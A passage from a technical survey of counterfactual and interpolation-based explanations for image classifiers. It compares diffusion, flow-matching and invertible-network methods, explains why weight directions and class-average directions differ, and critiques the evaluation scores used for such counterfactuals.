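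*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It first reconstructs the photograph from a caption, then replaces the class name in the caption, so that "a dog on a beach" becomes "a cat on a beach". This edit doesn't use the classifier. The method then adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the caption to raise the classifier's confidence while staying close to the original. The result may keep parts of the first edit that aren't needed to raise the classifier's confidence.

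The distance penalty in DiG-IN applies mainly to the background. This makes the pictures look tidy, but an unchanged background gives little evidence about whether the classifier uses it. To study backgrounds, DiG-IN reverses the penalty and searches for pictures that activate a particular entry of the feature vector. Raising the value of one entry linked to the class "fiddler crab" added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence changed greatly, although the crab itself hardly changed.

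None of these diffusion methods produces a natural interpolation. The intermediate images during denoising are noisy, and the steps in DiG-IN's search are meant to find a good final image. To get a row of interpolated images, one would have to generate several images with different target scores, and they might not change consistently.

### LeapFactual: removing one class and adding another

Flow matching, a newer technique, trains a network to predict a velocity: the direction and speed at which a point should move at each time t between 0 and 1. Training uses pairs of a starting point z₀ and an end point z₁. The computer picks a point on the straight line between them,

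z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁

and the network learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ there. Many lines pass close to any given point, so the network learns an average of their velocities. Following these velocities in small steps carries new points from one distribution to the other.

In the method of Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, z₀ is random noise and z₁ is the code of a real image from a separate generative model. The network v also receives the class c that the classifier predicts for that image. The training loss is the average of

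‖v(t, z_t, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

This gives a separate flow between noise and images for each predicted class. To explain a decision, the computer "lifts" the image's code towards the noise under its current class y, then "lands" it under the target class ŷ:

z_lift = z + γ · ∫₁⁰ v(t, z(t), y) dt
z_new = z_lift + γ · ∫₀¹ v(t, z(t), ŷ) dt

Here z(t) is the moving point, and γ sets the size of the leap. With γ = 1, one leap replaces all class information. A smaller γ blends the classes, and the method repeats the leap until the classifier predicts the target class.

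The method rests on a theorem by Cao's group. If the flow is trained perfectly, lifting removes exactly the information about the predicted class and keeps the rest, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. But "information about the class" includes everything that differs between the classes, whether or not the classifier uses it. Suppose a classifier distinguishes Peeky from Stretchy by the legs alone, and one entry of the code stands for colour. This entry averages −1 (blue) among animals classified as Peeky and +1 (red) among those classified as Stretchy, and is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes. Lifting a typical Peeky takes the entry from −1 to 0, and landing takes it to +1, so the animal turns red even though its colour has no influence on the classifier.

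With 15 leaps at γ = 0.1, LeapFactual produced pictures of handwritten digits that the classifier assigned to the intended digit 98.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a search over codes and 94.2% for a generator conditioned on the class. LeapFactual also preserved the writing style best, changing stroke thickness by about 8% on average, compared with 17% for the search and 9% for the conditional generator. It needs only the classifier's answers, not its gradients, so it could even explain the decisions of human annotators.

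A further option, "injection", keeps adding features of the target class after the predicted class has changed. Cao's group does this by making the landing slightly stronger than the lift, and calls the results "reliable" counterfactuals. They tested this on galaxy images with a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, and a stronger one trained on all of it. The pictures explain the weak classifier. They measured similarity to the original on a scale where 1 means identical.

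| Injection leaps | Weak classifier predicts the target | Strong classifier predicts the target | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 47.4% | 0.858 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 66.2% | 0.826 |
| 25 | 96.1% | 81.7% | 0.742 |

Without injection, the strong classifier assigns the intended class to fewer than half of the pictures. This disagreement between the classifiers helps users find the weak classifier's mistakes, but injection largely removes it. The additional changes make better galaxies, but the weak classifier's answer would have changed without them. Injected pictures are more useful as training data. Adding them raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, whereas adding the ordinary counterfactuals lowered it to 79.7%.

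LeapFactual can produce a usable interpolation, because the code after each small leap decodes to a clean picture that the classifier can score, but the paper mainly shows the end results. With more than two classes, the path may also pass through a third class.

### CounterFlow: straight from one class to the other

CounterFlow, the October 2026 method of Sevellec and colleagues, skips the noise and works directly on pixels. Its training pairs consist of two real images. The computer picks a source class y₀ and a target class y₁, draws 256 images that the classifier assigns to each, and matches every source image x₀ with the most similar target image x₁. It measures similarity by the distance between their codes in a separate, pretrained network. The velocity network v learns from two losses:

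‖v(x_t, t, y₀, y₁) − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + λ · t · CE(f(x_t + δv), y₁)

The first term is flow matching, with x_t on the straight line between the paired images. The second term moves x_t a small step δ along the predicted velocity and penalises the network if the classifier f doesn't assign the result to y₁ (CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard classification loss). The factor t makes this penalty stronger towards the end of the path, and λ, usually 0.1, sets its overall weight. The method makes a counterfactual by starting from the original image and following the velocity in 40 steps.

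The classifier assigned all of the resulting pictures to the target class on CIFAR-10, and 99.6% on MNIST. FastDiME, a faster relative of DiME, reached only 16% on CIFAR-10 and needs about 900 times as much computation as this method. The digits keep their slant and stroke thickness, and in the photographs the object changes while the background stays the same.

When Sevellec's group removed the classification loss, 68.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures still reached the target class. The classifier then contributed only by sorting the training images into classes, and because it was 94.8% accurate, its sorting nearly matched the true labels. Another classifier that sorted the images identically but relied on different attributes would have produced the same training pairs, and therefore the same pictures. The classification loss can make the pictures differ between such classifiers, but the transformation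 mostly works without it. Matching similar images may also keep backgrounds constant even if the classifier uses them.

Sevellec and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a deliberately impaired one that was only 86.3% accurate. All the pictures still reached the target class and were about as realistic as before. They count it as a strength that the method doesn't need an accurate classifier. For an explanation, it would matter more whether the pictures changed to reflect the impairment, which average realism can't show.

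CounterFlow returns only the endpoint as its explanation, although the intermediate pictures look clean. In most of the examples shown, the predicted class changes early, and the rest of the path makes the new class more convincing. A viewer who sees only the original and the endpoint could think the whole difference was needed to change the prediction, when the first few steps were enough. A row of pictures that stops shortly after the class changes would better show what changes the prediction.

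### Telling the classifier's changes from the generator's

A method can convincingly change an image's class without using a classifier. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, generate counterfactual images by learning what two datasets have in common and swapping what distinguishes them. They leave out the classifier to avoid its biases. Someone who wants to find those biases needs evidence that the images depend on the classifier, and realistic images alone don't provide it.

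One common check is to run the new picture through another classifier. Dombrowski's group found that simple, independently trained classifiers assigned the intended class to their counterfactuals far more often than to adversarial examples. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures how often the change of class carries over to a retrained model. These tests catch noise that affects only one network. But they could easily pass a picture generated without any classifier, and could reject one that correctly shows something peculiar to the classifier being explained.

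A more informative test is to change only the classifier, ideally to one with a known bias, and keep the generator, the original image and the random noise fixed. This is easy for methods with an independent generator. LeapFactual and CounterFlow require retraining the flow for each classifier and checking that differences between training runs don't explain the result. One can also undo a single change, such as the lipstick, and see whether the score moves. Methods that confine the edit to one region, such as the one in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024), at least rule out changes elsewhere.

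An INN avoids some of these doubts because it uses no helper classifier or outside generator that could add anything. But INNs also learn from data in which smiles and lipstick are correlated, so a step along w may still change both.

User studies of these methods often don't test whether the pictures reflect the classifier. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein asked participants to compare DiG-IN with the earlier method that uses a robust helper. Participants rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures as realistic and 81.3% as showing meaningful features of the target class, compared with 40.4% and 63.7% for the earlier method. They preferred DiG-IN's picture in 59.5% of comparisons and the earlier method's in 18.1%. Participants could answer all of these questions without knowing anything about the classifier, so a generator that ignored the classifier and produced realistic pictures of the target class would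 score well.

Singla and colleagues came closer to testing insight when they asked online workers what was changing in a row of faces. A majority of the workers recognised the target attribute in 99% of the rows for smiles, but only 50% for a fringe. For the biased smile classifier, the workers had to choose between "smile" and "smile and gender", and picked the second in only 12.5% of cases. Gender had changed in only a minority of the pictures, so many of the rows may have shown little sign of the bias. But the researchers counted "smile" as the correct answer throughout, so their reported accuracy of 87.5% for this classifier is the share of rows in which the workers did not report the bias.

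## Why one path changes several features at once

Even if every visible change in a row came from the step along the weight vector w and none from the generator, most rows would still show several attributes changing together. A viewer could not tell how much each attribute contributed to the score.

### The shortest step moves every feature

A classifier of Peeky and Stretchy might use just three features: the position of the legs, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. If its weights are (3, 2, 1), the logit is 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ plus a constant. Adding the weight vector to (z₁, z₂, z₃) raises the logit by the vector's squared length, 9 + 4 + 1 = 14.

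| Feature | Weight | Change | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Colour | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Block shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving only the legs would also work, but they would have to move by 14/3, or about 4.7, while the combined step has a length of √14, or about 3.7. A step's squared length is the sum of the squared changes to each feature (Pythagoras' theorem), so a small change to an unused feature adds almost nothing to the length but still raises the logit. The shortest step therefore always moves every feature with a nonzero weight.

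A viewer who could measure the changes perfectly would see them in the proportion 3 : 2 : 1, while the contributions are 9 : 4 : 1. The changes may not look like 3 : 2 : 1 either, because two units of colour could be a striking change from blue to purple, and three units of leg position a slight shift.

Looking at more rows doesn't separate the features' contributions, because every step is a multiple of the same w, whichever image it starts from, and so changes the features in the same proportions. Separating them requires rows with different proportions. For example, if one row changed the legs by 2 and the colour by 1 and raised the logit by 8, and another changed the legs by 1 and the colour by 2 and raised it by 7, the weights would be 3 for the legs and 2 for the colour.

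The problem gets worse with more features. With 100 features of weight 1, the shortest way to raise the logit by 10 is to move each by 0.1, which a viewer may not notice. This is an extreme case of the small combined changes that Bender and colleagues want to avoid.

The result also depends on how one measures length. If length is the sum of the absolute changes instead of the sum of their squares, the combined step has length 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the step that moves only the legs has length 4.7, so the shortest step changes only the legs. This isolates one attribute, but always the one with the largest weight, and the viewer does not learn that colour and shape also matter.

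The path even depends on the units in which the network stores each feature. Suppose the network stores block shape as a number ten times as large and gives it a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. The classifier still computes the same logit for every image. But the shortest step that raises the logit by 14 now changes the shape by only about 0.01 in the old units, so shape looks constant in the row and the viewer concludes that it is irrelevant.

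### Classifier weights and class averages

When features are correlated, the direction of the weights can differ from the direction in which the classes differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the difference for classifiers of brain recordings. A classifier's weights specify how to combine the measurements to get the answer. What they call the pattern specifies how each measurement varies with the answer. For a single score, it is proportional to

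Cov(z, f(z)) = Σw

where Σ is the table of how strongly the features vary together. In simulated recordings with 64 channels, the patterns they computed correlated with the true one at 0.96 or higher, and the raw weights at only 0.44 to 0.76. If one uses the class labels in place of the score, the pattern becomes the difference between the class averages, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show. This is the direction that ECINN uses.

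Two small examples show what can go wrong. In the first, a classifier has to tell light vases from dark ones in photographs taken under a lamp of varying strength. Let s be 1 for a light vase and −1 for a dark one, and let d be the lamp's strength relative to its average. The brightness of the vase in the photograph is z₁ = s + d, and the brightness of the wall behind it is z₂ = d. The wall's brightness does not depend on the vase, but subtracting it from the vase's brightness removes the effect of the lamp, since z₁ − z₂ = s. The best weights are therefore (1, −1).

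The starting image shows a dark vase in average light, at (−1, 0). A step along w to a score of 1 ends at (0, −1), so the vase gets lighter and the wall gets darker. A viewer might wrongly conclude that light vases tend to stand in front of dark walls. A step between the class averages ends at (1, 0) and changes only the vase, so the second row does not show that the classifier also uses the wall. Darkening the wall by 1 raises the score by 1 even if the vase stays the same.

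In the second example, a classifier distinguishes cows from camels by the animal's shape, z₁. The ground, z₂, equals z₁ plus random variation, where low values mean grass and high values mean sand. Cows average (−1, −1) and camels (1, 1). The ground adds no information about the animal beyond what its shape provides, so the best classifier ignores the ground and has weights (1, 0).

| Classifier | Step along w | Step between class averages |
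|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the wall | Vase lightens, wall darkens | Only the vase lightens |
| Ignores the ground | Only the animal changes | Animal changes, grass turns to sand |

In both examples, the step along w shows what the classifier uses, and the step between class averages shows how the classes differ.

A suppressor is a feature, like the wall, that is unrelated to the class but helps to cancel noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that the nearest counterfactual for the best linear classifier changes the suppressor whenever its noise is correlated with that of the informative feature. In their illustration, the suppressor moves about as far as the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues give an example where the suppressor gets twice the weight of the informative feature, so four fifths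 of the change in the score would come from a feature with no information about the class.

Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so they count this as a fault of counterfactuals. For someone who wants to know what the classifier uses, changing the wall is correct. But the row can mislead someone who reads it as a statement about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that manipulating a suppressor can leave the real target unchanged. Here, painting the wall black would raise the classifier's score but would not lighten the vase.

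Pahde and colleagues found the same divergence in the feature spaces of real image classifiers. In one experiment, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin cancer dataset and recorded how a timestamp changes the feature vector. They then estimated the direction of this change in two ways, from the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect timestamps and from the difference between the average feature vectors of images with and without them. The difference between averages was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers, although the weights separated the two groups of images better. The difference between averages is therefore more suitable for drawing a timestamp, but it doesn't show whether a given classifier relies on timestamps.

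### When the two directions coincide

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class averages. If the classes are also spherical, meaning that the features within each class vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ only changes the length of Δ, so the weights point in the same direction as Δ. ECINN's model assumes spherical Gaussian classes, although the averages it computes from real images may differ from the model's class centres.

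Spherical clouds in feature space don't make the attributes in the picture independent. Suppose an INN represents each picture of a cow or camel with two entries: the animal's shape, and the ground minus the shape. The class averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and both clouds are spherical if the random variations in the two entries are equally large. The classifier uses only the animal's shape, so w is (1, 0), which points from the cow average to the camel average. A step from a typical cow to a typical camel raises the first entry from −1 to 1 and leaves the second at 0. But to draw the picture, the network has to add the two entries to get the ground, so the ground also rises from −1 to 1. The grass turns to sand even though the step followed w and the classifier ignores the ground.

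The likelihood loss pushes INNs towards codes that form round clouds. This also keeps the pictures realistic, since a camel on grass would look unusual in this dataset. A realistic row along w can therefore behave like a row between class averages. Trained networks fit the assumed cloud only approximately, so one has to measure the strength of the effect in each case.

### Lipstick or the whole made-up face

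Hvilshøj and colleagues found an example of this with ECINN. They trained one network to recognise lipstick and another to recognise heavy makeup, then subtracted each original photograph from its counterfactual to get a heatmap of the changes. Apart from the sign, the two networks' heatmaps were almost identical. The lipstick heatmap highlighted the whole face, not just the lips, and the researchers concluded that the lipstick network had effectively learned to detect makeup in general. The heatmaps for smiles and high cheekbones also resembled each other.

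A network may use the eyes and cheeks to recognise lipstick, because people who wear lipstick often wear other makeup too. But a network that used only the lips could also produce a heatmap that highlights the eyes and cheeks. If people with lipstick wear more eye makeup on average, the difference between the class averages includes eye makeup whether or not the network responds to it.

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether ECINN leaves unrelated features unchanged. They randomly relabelled images of handwritten digits and marked each new label by the position of a white dot in the top left corner. ECINN moved the dot and kept the digit the same, as it should. However, the digits were independent of the labels by design, whereas lipstick is correlated with other makeup, so the test doesn't show that ECINN can change lipstick alone.

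A direct test would be to add only lipstick to photographs of faces without makeup and record the lipstick network's logit, then do the same with only eye makeup and blusher on the original photographs. If the eye makeup and blusher also clearly raise the logit, the network uses more than the lips. If only the lipstick raises it, the rest of the heatmap reflects the correlation between lipstick and other makeup. Sixt and colleagues can run such tests on Peeky and Stretchy by rendering the same animal twice with one attribute changed. Photographs have to be edited, and a clumsy edit might change the logit for other reasons, so real photographs of people wearing only lipstick, or only other makeup, would be a useful check.

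### Feature axes need not match attributes

The step (3, 2, 1) would be easy to split into three rows because each entry stands for one attribute. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer) describes how real networks instead spread one concept over many entries and use each entry for several concepts. Changing a single entry therefore changes several concepts a little.

Could a network learn tidy features just by looking at many images? Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem starts from at least two independent hidden factors that generate the images, so that

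p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

Infinitely many invertible functions h then recode the factors as ẑ = h(z) so that every entry of ẑ depends on every factor, but ẑ has the same distribution as z.

Rotation is the simplest case. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its hue, both with a standard bell curve, and define

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The cloud of points is round, so turning it by 45 degrees and mirroring it leaves it unchanged. A generator that first undoes this recoding produces the same images with the same frequencies, so you can't tell from unlabelled images, however many you have, which code uses a separate coordinate for each feature. In the recoded version, raising ẑ₁ by 1 raises both size and hue by about 0.71. The theorem also covers distributions that aren't round, such as uniform ones.

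An INN's likelihood loss doesn't determine which directions correspond to individual features either, because rotating a spherically symmetric distribution of feature vectors doesn't change the loss. The class labels help determine w, but not which part of w represents colour.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. Random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the features well.

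A method may still succeed in practice, because the theorem assumes that it uses only unlabelled images and that nothing restricts the possible generative models. (The theorem also assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.) Extra information can remove the ambiguity. With colour labels for some images, a researcher can look for the direction that corresponds to colour. Two renderings of one object that differ only in hue are even more useful, because their tidy codes differ in one entry, while their rotated codes differ in both. Videos can also help, since researchers often know how the factors in successive frames are related.

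Esser, Rombach and Ommer, in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, use pairs of images. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a separate INN to translate its feature vector into blocks of numbers, one for each concept and one for everything else. Pairs that share a concept define it, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours. For a pair of images a and b that share concept F, the training assumes that

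block F of b = σ · (block F of a) + √(1 − σ²) · noise

with σ between 0 and 1, while all other blocks of b are pure noise. Block F must therefore be similar in the two images, and the other blocks must be unrelated. A researcher can then change one block, keep the others fixed, translate the result back into a feature vector and see how the classifier responds.

In a classifier of coloured digits with an accuracy of about 97%, changing the digit block often changed the predicted digit, while changing the colour block hardly affected it. The method separated two attributes that share the same pixels and showed which one the classifier uses. A user can also define a concept, such as roundness, with two sketches, one round and one angular. An algorithm then transfers the style of the sketches to the training images. A ResNet-50 that classified animal faces responded to roundness but not to how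 grey the picture was.

The digits were coloured at random, so colour and digit were uncorrelated. Esser and colleagues had less success with faces. They trained the INN without pairs and moved in steps from the average face without a beard to the average face with one. In three of the four rows they show, the person's gender changed along with the beard, which they attribute to the strong correlation between the two in the data. Pairs would help only if they break that correlation. If both people in every bearded pair are men, the pairs share gender as well as beards, and the block for beards can represent either.

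### What a path can isolate in principle

A path can keep an attribute constant, such as the digits beside the moving dot, if that attribute varies independently of the class and of everything the classifier uses. A row can then separate relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, even when they occupy the same pixels. If an irrelevant attribute is correlated with a relevant one, the row may change both.

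A single path along w can isolate one relevant attribute only if the classifier uses no other. Separating several relevant attributes takes several paths, and someone has to supply the information that defines each attribute. If the directions for legs, colour and block shape were known, one row could change only the legs by 3, another only the colour by 2 and a third only the shape by 1. The logits beside these rows would rise by 9, 4 and 1 respectively.

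These numbers add up to 14 because the example is linear in the attributes. A real classifier might respond to colour only when the position of the legs is ambiguous. A row that changes only the colour would then show the effect of colour for one animal, and the same change could have no effect on another.

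## Measuring which attributes an interpolation changes

Without asking viewers, researchers can partly determine whether a row of interpolated images isolates features. If they know which attributes the classifier uses, they can measure which attributes change along the row and compare the two sets. This is rarely possible with ordinary photographs, so most of the evidence comes from synthetic images.

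### A dot in the corner

The simplest test is FakeMNIST, a dataset of relabelled digits in which each image has a white dot in one of the top ten pixels of the left-hand column. Those ten pixels make up 1.3% of the image, and the INN learned to predict the label from the dot without error. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that ECINN moved the dot and left the digit unchanged. At the boundary between two labels, the dot almost vanishes.

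Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent later measured this in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021). They trained one classifier to identify the dot and another to identify the digit, then calculated a Label Variation Score, which is how much each classifier's output differs between the original image and the counterfactual. ECINN's score was high for the dot and zero for the digit. Two methods that adjust pixels directly also altered the digit, and they reached the target label in only 68% and 84% of cases, compared with 100% for ECINN. However, those two methods were used to explain a conventional network, so the difference may not be due to the methods alone.

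FakeMNIST is an easy test. The dot and the digit occupy different pixels, and the digit is independent of the label, so it cancels out of ECINN's class averages. Only one attribute is relevant, so a method just has to separate it from irrelevant ones. A method could pass this test and still fail whenever attributes overlap or are correlated.

### Two animals with known biases

Two4Two, the dataset of Peekies and Stretchies from Schuessler and colleagues, is a harder test. Sixt and colleagues deliberately introduced two kinds of bias into their images.

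The position of the movable legs runs from 0 (inward) to 1 (outward). Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so a classifier that uses only the legs can't reliably tell the two apart between 0.48 and 0.52.

Colour helps in exactly these cases, because Peekies in the ambiguous range are more likely to be blue and Stretchies red. This tendency gradually disappears further from that range.

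Block shape, by contrast, is related to the class only where leg position already makes the class clear. Peekies with leg positions below 0.45 consist mostly of cubes, and Stretchies with leg positions above 0.55 consist mostly of rounded blocks. Between these values, all shapes are equally common. Block shape therefore predicts the class fairly well across the whole dataset, but adds no information for a classifier that can detect leg position. The background colour and the animal's posture and position are unrelated to the class.

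An ideal classifier would use the legs, fall back on colour when the legs are ambiguous, and ignore shape. Whether a trained network does this can depend on its design and even on its random starting weights.

### Changing one attribute at a time

To find out which attributes their INN used, Sixt and colleagues rendered pairs of images that differed in a single attribute and compared the logits. For each attribute, they calculated how often the predicted class flipped, the median size of the change in the logit, and the R² of a straight line fitted to predict the change in the logit from the change in the attribute. R² ranges from 0, when the line predicts nothing, to 1, when it predicts every change exactly.

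| Attribute | Class flips | Median logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Yaw (the direction the animal faces) | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |

The network used block shape, although it did not need to. Turning, tilting, bending or shifting the animal within the image changed the logit more than changing its block shape did. If "relevant" meant "has a large effect on the score", five supposedly irrelevant attributes would rank above block shape.

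Rounder blocks tend to push the logit in one direction, towards Stretchy, whereas rotating the animal raises it in some images and lowers it in others. Sixt and colleagues therefore count legs, colour and shape as relevant and the other attributes as irrelevant. This definition is reasonable for someone looking for biases, because a bias favours one class.

The R² of a straight-line fit misses some kinds of influence. If turning an animal hides its legs and makes the network less certain, the logit moves towards 0, which is up for a Peeky and down for a Stretchy. Yaw would then get an R² near 0 even though it affects the logit systematically. An R² near 0 shows that an attribute doesn't consistently favour one class, but the network may still respond to it.

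### Angles in feature space

Sixt and colleagues made a similar comparison inside the network. They gave one attribute a new random value, recorded how the feature vector changed, and measured the angle between this change and the weight vector w. If the angle is 90°, the logit stays the same, as it does with isofactuals.

The average angle was 79.9° for the legs, 85.3° for colour and 88.5° for shape. For every other attribute it was between 89.7° and 90.0°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so an angle can be close to 90° and still be unusually small. The cosine is easier to interpret because it gives the share of the movement along w, which was about 17.5% for the legs, 8% for colour, 3% for shape and 0.5% for the background. The order is the same as for R².

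The angles also show that w is more than a mixture of a leg direction, a colour direction and a shape direction. If those three directions were perpendicular to each other, they would account for less than 4% of w's squared length. One can't tell from the angles what the rest of a step along w does to the picture, so one has to measure the pictures.

### What changed in the pictures

To measure which attributes an interpolation changes, Sixt and colleagues trained an observer network on an unbiased version of Two4Two to predict the attribute values from an image. An observer trained on the biased images could learn to predict the shape from the legs, and its predicted shape would then change whenever the legs moved.

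They applied the observer to rows of INN interpolations that covered 99% of the range of logits. For each row and attribute, they took the difference between the highest and lowest readings, then averaged over the rows. The raw changes aren't directly comparable because the attributes have different ranges, so the last column below divides each change by the width of the attribute's range. This assumes that the readings use the same units as the ranges (radians for angles).

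| Attribute | Average change | Width of range | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 0.662 | 1 | 66% |
| Block shape | 0.624 | 1 | 62% |
| Colour | 0.440 | 1 | 44% |
| Pitch (tilt) | 0.186 | 1.05 | 18% |
| Horizontal position | 0.105 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Vertical position | 0.103 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Yaw | 0.102 | 6.28 | 2% |
| Bending | 0.059 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Background | 0.045 | 0.9 | 5% |

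The three relevant attributes changed far more than the others. Pitch changed the next most, by about 11°, although it has no consistent effect on the logit. The background changed less than most irrelevant attributes, but enough that some participants in the user experiment thought it mattered.

Some of the small changes may not be real. The difference between the highest and lowest readings is never negative, so the observer's errors inflate it. On test images, the observer's typical error for yaw was about 0.047. Five readings of an animal that doesn't turn, with independent errors of that size, would span about 0.11 on average, which is as much as the reported change. The typical errors for pitch (0.03) and the background (0.01) are too small to explain the changes in those attributes, unless the observer is less accurate on generated images than on rendered ones.

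The measure also does not capture the direction of a change. If the animal tilts forwards in some rows and backwards in others, a viewer who compares several rows can dismiss the tilt as accidental. The legs, colour and shape, however, changed consistently from row to row.

The images largely isolated attributes in the first sense, separating relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, though not cleanly. They didn't separate the relevant attributes from each other, because legs, colour and shape all changed in the same rows. For attributes that share the same pixels, the rows did better than a heatmap could, because they showed that the body's colour and shape both changed while it hardly bent. But they couldn't show how much colour and shape each contributed.

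A viewer who judged each attribute's importance by how much it changed would wrongly rank shape above colour. Shape changed almost as much as the legs and clearly more than colour, but colour had the stronger and more consistent effect on the logit. Shape probably changed more than colour because realistic rows tend to reproduce correlations in the training images. Shape correlates with the legs in most of those images, whereas colour does so only near the middle of the range.

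The dataset also doesn't test the hardest case, in which an attribute is correlated with the class but the classifier doesn't use it, as with the lipstick and the grass in earlier examples. Every attribute correlated with the class turned out to be relevant to this network, and every irrelevant attribute was independent of the class by design. The measurements therefore can't show whether a row would keep a correlated but unused attribute constant.

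Researchers can also train observers for photographs, but less reliably. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses an observer that predicts hair colour and sex from photographs of faces, with over 90% accuracy for every combination of the two. A method with a single direction per classifier changed both attributes at once, which matches the result for Peeky and Stretchy.

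### General scores for counterfactual images

Most papers on counterfactual images don't measure individual attributes against a known truth. They report general scores, usually for realism and for similarity to the original. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common one, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. Another, LPIPS, measures how much a pretrained network's activations differ between two images. By convention, lower is better for both.

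Hvilshøj and colleagues found that such scores are often better for tiny changes of the kind seen in adversarial examples. In one test of changing a seven into a nine, a picture that still looked like a seven got a distance score about ten times better than one that looked like a nine, because fewer pixels had changed. A score meant to reward interpretable pictures was better for an almost black image than for a readable eight. On handwritten digits, FID was better for a search over pixels (50) than for ECINN (91), although ECINN's digits looked much more realistic. On faces, FID ranked the same two methods correctly. The researchers recommend reporting several scores together, including one that uses an independent classifier.

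*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which presents a method for explaining detectors of faked images, raises a more basic objection to FID and LPIPS. Neither extreme is good for a counterfactual, because a value of zero means that nothing changed and a very high value means that the image was destroyed. LPIPS also hardly responds to a small edit that decides the classification, but responds strongly to a large, irrelevant one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds that FID is too low when the generated images share most of their pixels with the originals.

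Methods can also look better by failing on difficult images. In the comparisons in *Looking in the Mirror*, two methods that sometimes found no counterfactual got the best scores for distance, LPIPS and FID. Similarly, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced DiME, an older method called DiVE changed the classifier's answer about smiles in only 44.6% of cases. With more search steps it succeeded in 92.0%, but the share of faces that still counted as the same person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%.

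### Scores based on attributes

Counting changed attributes seems to be a more suitable measure for explanations. For faces, researchers often train a separate classifier to predict the 40 attribute labels in the CelebA dataset, then count how many predicted labels differ between the original image and the counterfactual. They usually prefer a low count.

The DiME paper objects that this punishes honest explanations. If a smile classifier also relies on several attributes that are correlated with smiling, a method that reveals all of them gets a worse count than one that edits only the mouth. The paper proposes the correlation difference instead:

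CD = Σ_a |c_qa − c′_qa|

Here q is the attribute the method is meant to change, such as smiling, and a runs over the attributes. c_qa is the correlation between the labels q and a in the dataset, and c′_qa is the correlation between the changes in q and a that the observer detects in the counterfactuals. A low score means that attributes change together to the same extent that they occur together. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, a much smaller gap than in the number of changed attributes (3.72 against 4.63).

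But the formula compares the pictures with the dataset, and the classifier may not use everything that is correlated in the dataset. For the classifier that tells cows from camels by the animal's shape and ignores the ground, a row that changes grass to sand as it changes the animal would score well, and a row that correctly leaves the ground alone would score worse. A low correlation difference also doesn't mean that few attributes changed, though later papers use it as a measure of sparsity, including *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which introduced FastDiME.

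Bender and colleagues tie their scores more closely to the classifier. One of them, the dominant rate, concerns the feature that the classifier relies on most. It is how often the counterfactuals mainly change that feature, divided by how often the feature determines the classifier's answer, so 100% is ideal. They tested it on images of a square on a plain background. The brightness of the square defines the class, but the classifier had learned to use the brightness of the background. DiME changed the classifier's answer in 31.9% of cases, but its dominant rate was 0%, so its images did not reveal the background bias. Bender and colleagues' own method, SCE, changed the answer every time and had a dominant rate of 103.9%.

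Their sparsity score is less informative about isolation. It takes the average change in all attributes except the most changed one, divides it by the largest change, and subtracts the result from 1. Changes like those in the Two4Two rows score about 0.2 if one lists only legs, shape and colour, but the same changes score about 0.7 if one lists all ten attributes, including the barely changed ones. The score also covers only cases where the method changed the classifier's answer. On the square images, a method called ACE got an almost perfect sparsity of 99.5%, but it had changed the answer in only 3.4% of cases.

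*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, from some of the same researchers, drops FID, LPIPS and distance, arguing that proximity favours the many small changes the group wants to avoid. It also concedes that the group's newer scores rely on other trained networks, so an edit that fools all of these networks counts as a success even if it means nothing to a person. SCE had earned some of its high scores on faces with masks and odd textures.

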